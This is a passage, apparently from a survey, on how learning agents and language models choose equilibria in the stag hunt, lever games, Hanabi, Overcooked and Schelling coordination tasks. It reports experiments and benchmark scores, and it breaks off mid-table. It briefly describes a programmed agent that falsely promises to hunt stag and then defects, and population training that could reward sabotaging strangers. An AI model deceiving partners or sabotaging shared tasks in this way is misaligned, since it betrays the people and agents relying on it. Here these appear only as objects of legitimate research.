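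These thresholds are also too high for the opening round of a repeated game. Suppose both players in a ten-round game plan to keep hunting stag if both open with it, and otherwise to hunt hare for the remaining rounds. Opening with stag then earns a total of 40 if the partner also opens with stag and 18 if not, while opening with hare earns 21 and 20 respectively. Stag is the better opening if the partner has more than about a 10% chance of choosing it. An agent that thinks ahead should therefore be willing to try stag at a probability far below 2/3.

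In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested a four-player stag hunt on groups made up of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. A player who hunts hare always gets 3. A player who hunts stag gets 10 if all four do, and nothing otherwise. In a single round, stag has the higher expected payoff if the chance that all three partners choose it is above 30%, or about 67% per partner if they choose independently. When the agents could not send messages, the cooperation rate was 0%.

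The prompt announced ten rounds, although the groups played three. Over ten rounds, a single attempt at stag loses at most 3 points and could gain 70, so a 4% chance that everyone joins in would justify it. The models did not try it. The prompt may have contributed, since it described hare as the safe, low-risk outcome and included an instruction to analyse the risk of coordination failure.

Groups made up of two pairs of models, with each pair from the same family, cooperated 52.2% of the time under the same rules. Madmoun and Lahlou interpret this as a built-in coordination advantage. That fits the difference between self-play and cross-play, since a model's behavior is more similar to that of models in its own family than to that of unrelated models. However, pairing models also changes which models are in the group.

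Copies of one model can coordinate on stag even when the payoffs favour it much less. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B play for 20 rounds. Stag pays 20 if all ten choose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always pays 12. Stag therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the probability that all nine partners choose it is above 0.6. If they act independently, each must choose it with a probability above about 0.94.

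Ilami and Heydari measured each group's total payoff, giving later rounds less weight. A group would score about 2,566 if every agent always chose stag and about 1,540 if every agent always chose hare. Groups whose agents couldn't see each other's individual choices averaged 2,082. A round without unanimous stag never gives the group a higher total than a round of all hare, so rounds of unanimous stag must make up at least 53% of the total weight. Showing the agents more of each other's past choices made no significant difference.

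This group should have hunted hare according to risk dominance, but that calculation assumes the nine partners choose independently, which is wrong for copies of one model reading nearly the same prompt. If the partners always made the same choice, a 60% chance that they would choose stag would be enough to justify hunting it, because the whole group would succeed or fail together. The prompt also said that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag, which comes close to recommending it. Ilami and Heydari required unanimity because the model coordinated too easily under any weaker rule.

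*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) used payoffs of 5 for stag-stag, 3 for hare against stag, 1 for hare-hare and 0 for a lone stag hunter. The threshold is 1/3, so stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and the results cannot distinguish between the two criteria. Pairs of Llama-3.2-3B agents still hunted stag only 52.7% of the time.

Each agent's prompt described one of 16 personality types. Agents described as guided by feeling chose stag significantly more often than those described as guided by thinking. When 50 agents played on a network, they chose stag 51% to 59% of the time, depending on who was connected to whom. A small model playing an assigned character may not be following either criterion for selecting an equilibrium.

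### Does training for helpfulness lead to stag?

Affonso's cross-provider study measured cooperation in ten games that tempt players to gain at the group's expense, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer's identity predicted the rate better than the model's size or generation did. At first glance, these results seem to support the plausible idea that training language models to be helpful makes them more likely to trust their partners and hunt stag.

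Part of that gap reflects a difference in opponents, since Claude Opus 4.6 met only fixed strategies, while GPT-5 Nano also met other models. But cooperation also varied widely within Claude Opus 4.6's frontier group, where models faced the same kinds of opponents. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's method of training models on written principles produces more consistent behaviour, but adds that observational data cannot identify the cause.

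Helpfulness training in general is unlikely to be the cause, because all these developers use some form of it and their models still differ. OpenAI's models alone ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. A more specific feature of training could be responsible, but the comparison cannot isolate it.

These games also differ from the stag hunt in what cooperation requires. Cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma means accepting a lower payoff to benefit the partner, whereas a selfish agent will hunt stag if it expects its partner to do the same. A model could therefore defect in every one-shot prisoner's dilemma and still play the stag hunt well.

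The results are also harder to interpret because the experimenters gave the models different goals. Madmoun and Lahlou told their models only to maximize their personal score. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), who studied unreliable reports in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, told theirs to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium. A high rate of stag under that instruction may reflect obedience more than any disposition acquired in training. Isolating the effect of training would require comparing the same model before and after training, with neutral instructions and payoffs that make hare risk-dominant.

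Madmoun and Lahlou did vary experience, but only through the prompt and in a game other than the stag hunt. Their models played short prisoner's dilemmas and other games, and after each stage Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons for the next. In the final game, where players contribute to a common pool and can punish each other, these agents earned 153.6 on average, compared with 211.7 for agents with no earlier games. When the researchers replaced the lessons with generic advice, such as to consider the options carefully, the average rose to 251.1.

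So the lessons caused the damage, not playing the earlier games. The agents carried over the conclusion that others will defect, which was sound in the short games but harmful in the longer one. The same mechanism could plausibly turn an agent away from stag, since that choice depends heavily on what the agent expects of others, but the experiment did not test this.

### What messages change

In the four-player stag hunt, Madmoun and Lahlou let each agent broadcast one non-binding word before choosing. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% in the mixed groups and from 52.2% to 100% in the groups of related pairs. They report the same pattern for GPT-4o and o1-preview, which never cooperated without messages but coordinated perfectly when they could send them.

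These payoffs make it easier for messages to help players coordinate. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, as in the version of the game where messages helped Clark and colleagues' human players most. All the experiments described here with messages between language models fix the payoff for hare, so they don't test whether messages would still help in the case that concerned Aumann, where a player who plans to hunt hare gains by falsely promising to hunt stag.

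Messages are also less reliable for coordination when agents know they can't see all of them. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, repeated the four-player game for five rounds and restricted whose messages each agent could see. The agents knew about the restriction in one condition but not in the other, where the prompt also left out the number of players. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four hunted stag, over 20 games per cell.

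| Whose messages each agent sees | Agents know the arrangement | Agents do not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| One central agent's (the centre sees all) | 0% | 80% |

Missing information cannot by itself explain the collapse, because agents who saw only two of the three other messages still coordinated perfectly when they weren't told about the gap. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that an agent told about its limited view starts to worry about the intentions of players it cannot hear. This is plausible but uncertain, because the prompt change also raised the rate from 70% to 100% in the top row, where no messages were missing. Leaving out the number of players may also have mattered, since an agent that sees two messages and does not know there are four players can easily assume it has heard from everyone.

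Liu and colleagues tested the effect of false information more directly. Copies of one model chose in turn after seeing public reports of what earlier players had done. In some of the games, the stag hunt succeeded only if at least three of five players joined. Stag hunters got 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while hare hunters got 2. An agent that hunts stag needs at least two of its four partners to join, so stag is worthwhile if each partner joins with a probability of at least about 0.39. This is another game where stag does well even against partners who choose by coin toss.

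The experimenters secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the payoff calculation. When they reversed one of the five agents' choices, at least three agents had originally chosen stag in 97% of rounds. When they reversed four, this fell to 78%, and the hunt succeeded in only 12% of rounds. The models were slow to give up on stag, which lowered their payoffs considerably when the recorded choices no longer matched their own.

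The models responded to what they saw. A simple rule that compares the share of stag reports with the threshold matched 83% of choices across seven models, and versions that also used earlier rounds matched up to 85%. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because a rule that usually predicts stag will often be right about models that usually choose it. Agreement was only about 62% for Llama-3.1-8B.

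An agent that breaks its promise does more lasting harm. El Mir and colleagues programmed one of the four players always to announce stag and then hunt hare, which made a successful stag hunt impossible. The other three hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek typically switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama kept returning to stag. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 per round on average, and Qwen and Llama earned 0.45, although hunting hare would have guaranteed each of them 3.

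Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 70.9% of choices in Affonso's games, but only 4.1% of the time after a partner had defected. This fits its behavior in a four-player group with Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-4o, where it permanently stopped cooperating after a betrayal in all 17 of its trials. GPT-4o did the same in every trial in four-player groups but in fewer than half of its trials in groups of five and six, so a model's response to betrayal in one group does not reliably predict its response in another.

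## Training rules for meeting strangers in the lever game and Hanabi

Unlike the two equilibria in the stag hunt, most equilibria in the lever game can't be distinguished by their payoffs. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, each gets 0.9 for one particular lever and 1 for any of the other nine. If they pull different levers, neither gets anything.

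Matching on any lever is a Nash equilibrium, and the tenth lever gives a smaller reward than the other nine. But strangers have no way to single out one of those nine, so if each picks among them at random, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. They get 0.9 every time if both pull the tenth lever.

When Hu and colleagues trained self-play agents on the lever game in 2020, the agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs. Self-play gives agents no reason to settle on the odd lever, since two agents that train together can always earn more by agreeing on another lever.

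The odd lever is a good choice only if enough other players pull it. Suppose a fraction $f$ of strangers pull it and the rest choose evenly among the other nine. The odd lever then pays $0.9f$ on average and any other lever pays $(1-f)/9$, so the odd lever is better if $f$ is above about 11%. A player who thinks strangers are equally likely to pull any of the ten levers puts $f$ at 10%, and should pull one of the other nine.

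### Agreeing on a rule but not on a lever

Hu and colleagues asked what several companies should do if their agents will have to cooperate in situations that nobody can specify in advance. The companies may agree on a learning rule, but they can't train their agents together. They can't agree on names for things either, so one company's lever 4 may be another's lever 7. Each company trains a full team by the agreed rule, keeps one member, and sends it to play a single game with the members that the others kept. Finding a rule that does well in this test is the problem of zero-shot coordination. (Hayler and colleagues set the same problem for language models that write the agents' programs.)

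In ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and colleagues described in 2010, the teammates are given, and the task is to build an agent that does as well as possible with them, even if they are badly suited to playing with strangers. Treutlein and colleagues use the lever game to show how this differs from zero-shot coordination. If the teammates come from self-play, each has settled on one of the nine better levers, and the best an ad hoc agent can do is guess which one. In zero-shot coordination, the partner comes from a designer facing the same problem, and both agents should pull the odd lever. In the sum above, $f$ is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Each agent's choice is right for its own partners, but the two agents would earn nothing if paired with each other.

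### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' own proposal, other-play, is self-play with shuffled labels. It relies on the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever is not. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $J$ the expected reward, other-play looks for the policy that achieves

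$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second part after relabelling. In practice, the training program draws a new relabelling for each agent at the start of every episode, so the two agents act in differently labelled copies of the same game.

A team that always pulls lever 4 earns 1 in self-play. Other-play relabels the levers, so the partner's lever 4 could be any of the nine that pay 1, and the same strategy earns only 1/9 on average. Relabelling doesn't affect the odd lever, so a team that always pulls it earns 0.9. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, other-play agents learned to choose the odd lever and earned 0.9 with both training partners and strangers.

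The objective doesn't guarantee that training will find the odd lever, though. A learner that starts by pulling all ten levers equally often pulls the odd one 10% of the time, and it only becomes the better choice at about 11%. Small improvements from exactly that starting point therefore lead away from the odd lever. Hu and colleagues' agents found it anyway, but a designer who copied only the objective might not get the same result.

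Other-play also gives up reward. Two agents with any shared way of singling out one of the other nine levers could get 1, so the loss here is only 0.1. But other-play would still choose the odd lever if its reward were 0.12, because that is more than 1/9, the expected reward when both agents choose at random among the other nine.

Other-play doesn't help in the plain corridor, where robots pass on the left or the right. Left and right are symmetric, so the best it can do is ½. A third option, such as slowing down, could serve the same purpose as the odd lever, but some games have no such option. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses this problem in a game where two agents have to pick the same card without communicating, and other-play leaves them with no signal to coordinate on. The proposed method, MATE, lets each agent read what the other is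 attending to, so that they can converge on one card. This solves the problem by adding information to the game, much as a public coin toss does in the corridor.

### Repeat or switch

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best rule for designers without shared labels, but their proof assumed that other-play has a single best policy. Treutlein and colleagues showed that it can have several, and that agents using different ones can fail to coordinate.

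They first turned the informal problem into a game between principals, who each choose a learning algorithm as their strategy. Each principal receives a copy of the same cooperative task with randomly drawn labels, trains a complete team on it, and contributes one member to a new team. The members' policies are translated back to the original labels and scored together. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that scores highest if every principal uses it.

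Now take a lever game with two levers and two rounds. Matching pays 1 and a mismatch costs 1, and after the first round each player sees what the other pulled. The first round is a coin toss. If the players miss each other, the second round is a coin toss as well, because the players are interchangeable and neither has more reason than the other to change levers. But if they match, they finally have something in common, namely the lever they both just pulled. They can both repeat it or both switch to the other one. In the second round after a match, the payoffs are:

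| | B repeats | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A repeats | 1 | −1 |
| A switches | −1 | 1 |

This is the same problem as in the corridor, with "same as before" and "different from before" in place of left and right. Relabelling cannot remove the choice, because an agent's labels stay fixed for the whole episode, so "the same lever again" means the same thing under any labels. Repeating and switching are both optimal under other-play. Two agents with the same habit average 0.5 over the two rounds, and two with opposite habits average −0.5. If training produces each habit half the time, the cross-play average is 0.

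Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies in each of two games and found this clash in practice. They suggest it may also explain an 8-point gap between self-play and cross-play scores for the basic version of other-play in the card game Hanabi, which others might have attributed to imperfect training.

Treutlein and colleagues fix this by adding a tie-breaker. Each principal trains several policies by other-play, scores them with a function that ignores labels, and keeps the one with the highest score. The function could measure how strongly the players' actions are correlated, which would favour repeating, but the one they tested was arbitrary. It reduces each game record to its pattern of repetition, then feeds it to a neural network with random weights that every principal generates from the same seed. Choosing among up to 32 policies brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical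 maximum. They also proved that other-play with tie-breaking is an optimal solution to the label-free problem, and that no principal gains by using something else if the others use it.

They still consider the result unsatisfactory, because principals who can agree on the seed of a random network have made the kind of arbitrary agreement that zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. The formal problem forbids shared names for levers but allows the same kind of agreement as part of the algorithm.

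A second game reveals a deeper problem, which a tie-breaker can't fix. This game has three rounds, and in the last one only the first player has an extra task. The task is unrelated to matching levers, but it makes the players distinguishable. Other-play can therefore learn that after a mismatch one particular player switches levers and the other doesn't, which guarantees a match in round two. The choice of which player switches is as arbitrary as left or right, and Treutlein and colleagues think sensible strangers would toss coins again. But coin-tossing scores lower when all principals follow the same algorithm, so no optimal solution to the label-free problem would use it. A tie-breaker can't select it, because it chooses only among policies that are optimal under other-play.

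Harsanyi and Selten's theory also ignores labels. It describes a game in a standard form with less structure than the tasks that learning agents face, and Treutlein and colleagues found that applying symmetries to that form rules out too much coordination. In the two-round game, for example, if each round's levers could be relabelled separately, the players could not identify "the same lever again" and would have to choose at random in both rounds. How much coordination strangers can achieve depends on which relabellings the theorist allows, and neither approach determines which ones to allow.

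Treutlein and colleagues propose that principals should be able to share high-level ideas for an algorithm but not seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. For example, a preference for simple policies might justify repeating the lever without an explicit agreement, if all the principals find the same policy simple.

### Hints in Hanabi

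Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, poses these problems on a larger scale. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the players try to lay down each colour in order. In the two-player game, each holds five cards. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. A hint identifies every card in the partner's hand that has a chosen colour or number. Discarding a card recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order. The score is the number of cards successfully played, up to 25, and it usually drops to zero if the team loses all its lives.

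Because hints are so few, players need conventions to make each one convey more than its literal content. Self-play agents invent strange conventions. Hu and colleagues found that one agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

In 2020, Hu and colleagues used the permutations of Hanabi's five colours as the symmetries for other-play. This raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left self-play scores almost unchanged. Training agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable, a task unrelated to symmetry, raised the cross-play average slightly more, to 17.65, without other-play. Agents trained with both methods averaged 22.07. Hu and colleagues attribute the effect of the prediction task to the agents relying more on the information they actually had about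 the cards.

Shuffling the colours prevents an agent from giving "red" a secret meaning, but it doesn't prevent a convention like "any colour hint means play your fifth card", which one of the other-play agents had learned. Network size also mattered, as the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly with each other while more complex ones had more ways to differ.

The team also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45% and 85% of games respectively. (Teams kept their points after losing all their lives in this test.)

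### Off-belief learning

Other-play needs a list of symmetries, and it doesn't prevent conventions that break no symmetry. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tried to stop agents from reading meaning into each other's actions, and then to reintroduce that meaning step by step.

The method begins with a policy $\pi_0$ that acts at random. A learner then builds a new policy, $\pi_1$, under two assumptions that don't fit together. It interprets everything that has happened so far as if $\pi_0$ had done it, and it plans as if everyone will follow $\pi_1$ from now on. The value of action $a$ to player $i$ is

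$$Q(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[R(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big]$$

Here $\tau^i$ is what the player has seen and done, and $B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ gives the probability of each full history $\tau$ consistent with it, assuming $\pi_0$ made every past move. $s$ is the current state in that history, $R$ is the immediate reward, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau')$ is the value of continuing with $\pi_1$ from the resulting history $\tau'$. The policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, so a small $T$ makes the best action nearly certain.

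A player who acts at random gives hints without regard to their usefulness. If such a player says that a card is green, its partner learns only that the card is green. But $\pi_1$ still gives useful hints, because it is trained on the assumption that its partner will act sensibly on the literal facts.

In a game where players take turns, this procedure has only one solution. At the last move, the value of each action depends only on the rewards and on beliefs that $\pi_0$ has already fixed. Those values determine the last move, which determines the value of the move before it, and so on back to the start. In ordinary self-play, beliefs are not fixed in advance, because the meaning of a hint and the way players use it depend on each other.

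A small game illustrates the trade-off. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which, earning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by switching on a light at no penalty, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet at a penalty of 5, or quit and earn 1. Bob can also decline to guess and earn 0.5. Self-play agents use the light. They earn 10 if their partner reads it the same way and lose 10 otherwise, and in ten runs the two readings were about equally common. An off-belief agent playing Bob learns nothing from the light, since a random Alice would switch it on for either pet. Alice therefore removes the barrier, and every pair earns 5.

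Repeating the procedure brings conventions back in a controlled way. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level-1 player, a level-3 agent interprets them as those of a level-2 player, and so on. If a level-2 agent sees its partner pass up an apparently good move, it will infer that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. The table gives average two-player Hanabi scores from 2021. The last column pairs each agent with one trained to imitate people's games on a website.

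| Method | Training partner | Stranger, same method | Imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents had varied network designs, so their row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, level 1 scored almost 21 points without any conventions, and three more rounds of the procedure closed nearly all of the gap between level 1 and self-play.

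Other-play agents coordinate less well with differently trained partners than their cross-play score suggests. In Hanabi they consistently settled on number hints as the signal to play a card, plausibly because the training had scrambled the colours. They therefore understood each other but averaged only 4.05 with an agent that Hu and colleagues had trained to prefer colour hints. Off-belief learning has a unique answer, but its level 4 agents were still better suited to some partners than to others, averaging 21.78 with the colour-hint agent and only 14.46 with an other-play agent.

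The uniqueness result also fails if players move at the same time. In the one-shot corridor there is no past to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either side. Hu and colleagues point out that a designer can impose an artificial order on the moves and hide the first move from the second player, who then assumes that it was random. This makes the policy unique, but it does badly in the lever game. Against a random partner, the odd lever has an expected reward of 0.09 and each of the others 0.1, so the second player picks among the other nine. The first player anticipates this and does the same, and they match one time in nine. Off-belief learning therefore doesn't solve the lever game, as other-play does, although it is the stronger method in Hanabi.

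### Varied partners and varied kitchens

Designers can also keep the learning objective and change the agent's training partners. A common method, fictitious co-play, trains a population of self-play agents with different seeds, saves copies from several stages of training, and then trains a new agent to work with all of them. This is a form of ad hoc teamwork in which the designers train the teammates themselves. Hu and colleagues had already tried training a population of agents in 2020, and concluded that it must fail in the lever game. However large the population, each member pulls one of the nine better levers, so the new agent never has a reason to try the odd one.

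Varied partners help more when an agent can watch its partner and respond. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) used a grid on which two agents have to reach different green squares. A pair trained by self-play learns that red goes up and blue goes down, so its agents fail with partners that learned the reverse. An agent that has practised with both kinds of partner can learn to go to the square its partner isn't heading for. But agents trained by fictitious co-play failed when the squares were moved slightly, because they had seen only one layout.

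Jha and colleagues took the opposite approach, training agents with a single self-play partner and a new layout in every episode. These agents reached 0.931 of the maximum reward with strangers on a layout they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for an ideal partner. A habit such as "red goes up" helps little when the squares keep moving, so the agents have to learn something more general.

The team then trained agents to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score by delivering soup, in kitchens generated from a space of about $10^{17}$ possible layouts. These agents scored higher with human partners than agents trained with a population did, and people rated them above all the alternatives.

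Overcooked is a questionable test of equilibrium selection, however. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) traced most failures between strangers in the original game to poor coverage of its possible situations. An unfamiliar partner leads the agent into positions it never met in training, and it plays badly there whether or not their conventions conflict. Both kinds of variety would help with that problem. Gessler and colleagues' new version of the game adds chance events and information that only one cook has. In that version, even exhaustive coverage was not enough for agents to coordinate well, and some tasks require partners to work out a protocol during play.

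Later work also suggests that varied layouts don't remove conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) put two agents on a grid where both had to go to the *same* one of two goals. Agents trained on many layouts coped well with new goal positions but did markedly worse with new partners. Agents also had different conventions in Overcooked. In one kitchen, when a cook holding an onion stood just below a pot, some agents preferred to walk left and others to use the pot.

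Zhang and colleagues used this disagreement by training a population of agents on many layouts and then training a new agent with that population, again on many layouts. When both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar, the new agent earned about twice as much as an agent trained on varied layouts alone. It also scored highest with 73 human participants. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without success. Zhang's agent also had to predict the next state of the game and hence, implicitly, its partner's next move. Its cross-play scores dropped without this task.

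*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) produces varied partners without building new environments. It subtracts a penalty from a partner's reward when the partner comes near a chosen state, such as a particular square, which forces the partner to find another way of doing the task. The main agent practises with these partners and with copies of itself but never receives the penalty. As training goes on, the method becomes less likely to penalise states that the task requires, such as the place where a cook picks up ingredients.

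The gain from state blocking was largest in a game where four agents have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Plain self-play scored 990 with training partners but 77 with strangers. Fictitious co-play scored 236 with strangers, and state blocking scored 957. In an Overcooked kitchen called Counter Circuit, state blocking's cross-play score was 168, which fell to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the self-play partners, so the agent needed both. It also did best with 40 human participants in all five kitchens. Kang and colleagues tuned the method separately for each environment, which may have raised its scores somewhat, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 957 and 236.

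Searching for partners that are as different as possible can backfire. One approach rewards a population of agents for scoring well in self-play and badly in cross-play, which they can do by sabotaging the game whenever they meet a stranger. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, prevent this by requiring every partner's policy to be a best reply to *some* possible partner. In the corridor, this rule allows robots that swerve left or right, since practising with them teaches an agent something about other conventions. It excludes a robot that parks in the middle, which no agent can learn to get past.

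Population size also matters. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) simulated many partners efficiently by having them share a network but keep separate decision modules. They tested several methods in a one-move game with a 50-by-50 payoff table. With a population of only two, every method did well in self-play but much worse in cross-play. Their own method improved markedly as they added more members.

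Coordinating with a stranger is harder when the partner is often out of sight. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, trained agents to estimate where a hidden partner is and what it will do next. With 12 unfamiliar partners in an open kitchen, their agent averaged 249, compared with 166 for the best earlier method. In a kitchen where the earlier methods scored between 18 and 24, it scored 25, a difference within the margin of error.

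### Tests since 2025

Most of the Hanabi scores above come from agents of the same kind playing each other. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) provides a common outside partner. The team trained stand-ins for human players on 101,096 two-player games from a Hanabi website and refined them by self-play, with a penalty for straying from human habits. Other researchers can't download the stand-ins, and each entry gets 1,000 games with them. The published two-player results include these:

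| Method | Human games used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to imitated players, all data | 101,096 | 22.59 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best reply to imitated players, public data | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |

Off-belief learning, which used no human data, beat every agent that Dizdarević and colleagues trained on the small public set of human games. An agent trained to play a best reply, using more than 50 times as much data, did better still. However, the stand-ins for human partners were built from the same games, so that agent was unusually well matched to them. A developer's choice between the two approaches may depend on how much is known about the partners.

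Other-play's median score was 19, but its mean was much lower because some games ended with all lives lost and so scored zero. Fictitious co-play's average was only slightly higher, even though it trained with 144 partners. The language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9.91 over only 100 games, even with the site's conventions in its prompt.

The games used to build the stand-ins all come from one online community whose players follow a shared family of conventions, so a high score with the stand-ins shows compatibility with those players more than with people in general. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the final test has to be play with real people.

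Some of the benefit of other-play may be available without it. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), by Forkel and colleagues, uses ordinary policy-gradient training with an unusually large bonus for acting unpredictably. After training, the agent always takes its most likely action. The bonus penalizes committing to one of several equivalent options, so the agent learns to treat symmetric situations alike without anyone listing the symmetries. Forkel and colleagues report that this can greatly improve cross-play between seeds, and they recommend trying a much wider range of bonuses than usual.

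They also found games in which the recipe misses the best policy of this kind. The lever game seems to be one. Nine of its ten levers pay the same, and the odd one pays slightly less. A large enough bonus keeps an agent pulling all ten almost equally often, but its most likely action is still one of the nine, and chance decides which one in each run.

Wolski and colleagues found nearly equal cross-play scores within and between variants of one other-play program. Their study comes closest to the test Treutlein and colleagues wanted, in which developers share an idea but no code. The 95% confidence intervals were 4.61 to 5.17 within a variant and 4.75 to 4.94 between variants, which suggests that any real difference is small. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for off-belief learning. They trained 176 policies, but none of their changes altered the list of symmetries,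 which separate developers using other-play would each have to work out themselves.

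## Schelling's coordination questions put to language models

Other-play ignores the options' names because strangers may not share them, but people who have to coordinate without talking look for hints in names and other incidental details. The economist Thomas Schelling described this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his account, a focal point stands out to all the players, so each expects the others to choose it. Suppose two people win a prize only if they name the same number between 1 and 100. If they chose at random, they would match one time in a hundred, but many people choose 1, 50 or 100, so they match far more often.

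A focal point doesn't have to be fair. In one of Schelling's examples, two army commanders each decide where to halt. A river may be the obvious line even if it leaves one side with less land, and the commander who gets less still prefers stopping there to fighting over the difference. In *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) distinguish focal points based on payoffs, such as an equal split, from those based on labels. Labels make for a cleaner experiment because people may choose an equal split out of a preference for equality, while hardly anyone prefers the word "heads" for its own sake.

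Schelling's own evidence was informal. In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked some participants to give any answer they liked and others to match an unseen partner's answer. Those trying to match gave the same answers much more often, so they were not just naming their own favourites.

### Two explanations of how people match

In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player names whatever comes to mind. A level-1 player predicts that pick and copies it, a level-2 player copies level 1, and so on. Everyone above level 0 therefore chooses what they believe is the most popular spontaneous answer.

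A player using team reasoning asks which rule would serve both players best if both followed it. Suppose the options are Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. If most people would spontaneously pick Florida, level-k reasoning leads to Florida. A team reasoner might instead notice that Ontario is the only one in Canada. "Choose the odd one out" is a good rule for both players to follow because it identifies a single answer regardless of anyone's preferences.

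Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested these explanations in Amsterdam and Nottingham, using cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative of level-k. Some participants picked an option, some guessed what another participant would pick, and some tried to coordinate. If people coordinate by predicting each other's spontaneous picks, coordinators should do about as well as guessers. Team reasoning allows coordinators to do much better by choosing something that few people would pick for its own sake.

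The coordination index measures how well they did. It is the probability that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer:

$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $m_j$ is the number who chose option $j$. Suppose ten people choose among five times of the week. Six say Saturday night, two say Friday lunchtime, and two others give one answer each. The index is $(6 \times 5 + 2 \times 1)/90$, or about 0.36. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index of 1.78. Random choice scores 1 on average, and complete agreement among five options scores 5.

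In Amsterdam, people averaged 1.12 when picking, 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when coordinating. Guessing was little better than picking, so the coordinators must have been doing something else, which supported team reasoning. In Nottingham, the averages were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18. Guessing accounted for most of the improvement over picking, which supported cognitive hierarchy theory. People seem able to reason in either way, depending on the task.

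### The same questions for models

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave all 28 questions, 14 from each city, to more than 20 language models. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 under each of three random orders of the options. The instructions were again to pick, guess or coordinate, but the prompt described the partner as another language model. The main analysis covers seven open-weight Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models from 2024 and 2025.

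All seven models pooled together agreed more than people did when picking, but their lead shrank when guessing or coordinating. They stayed competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people clearly beat them in Nottingham. Models from a single family did substantially better than the mixed pool, as the normalised scores for two of the families show.

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
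| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
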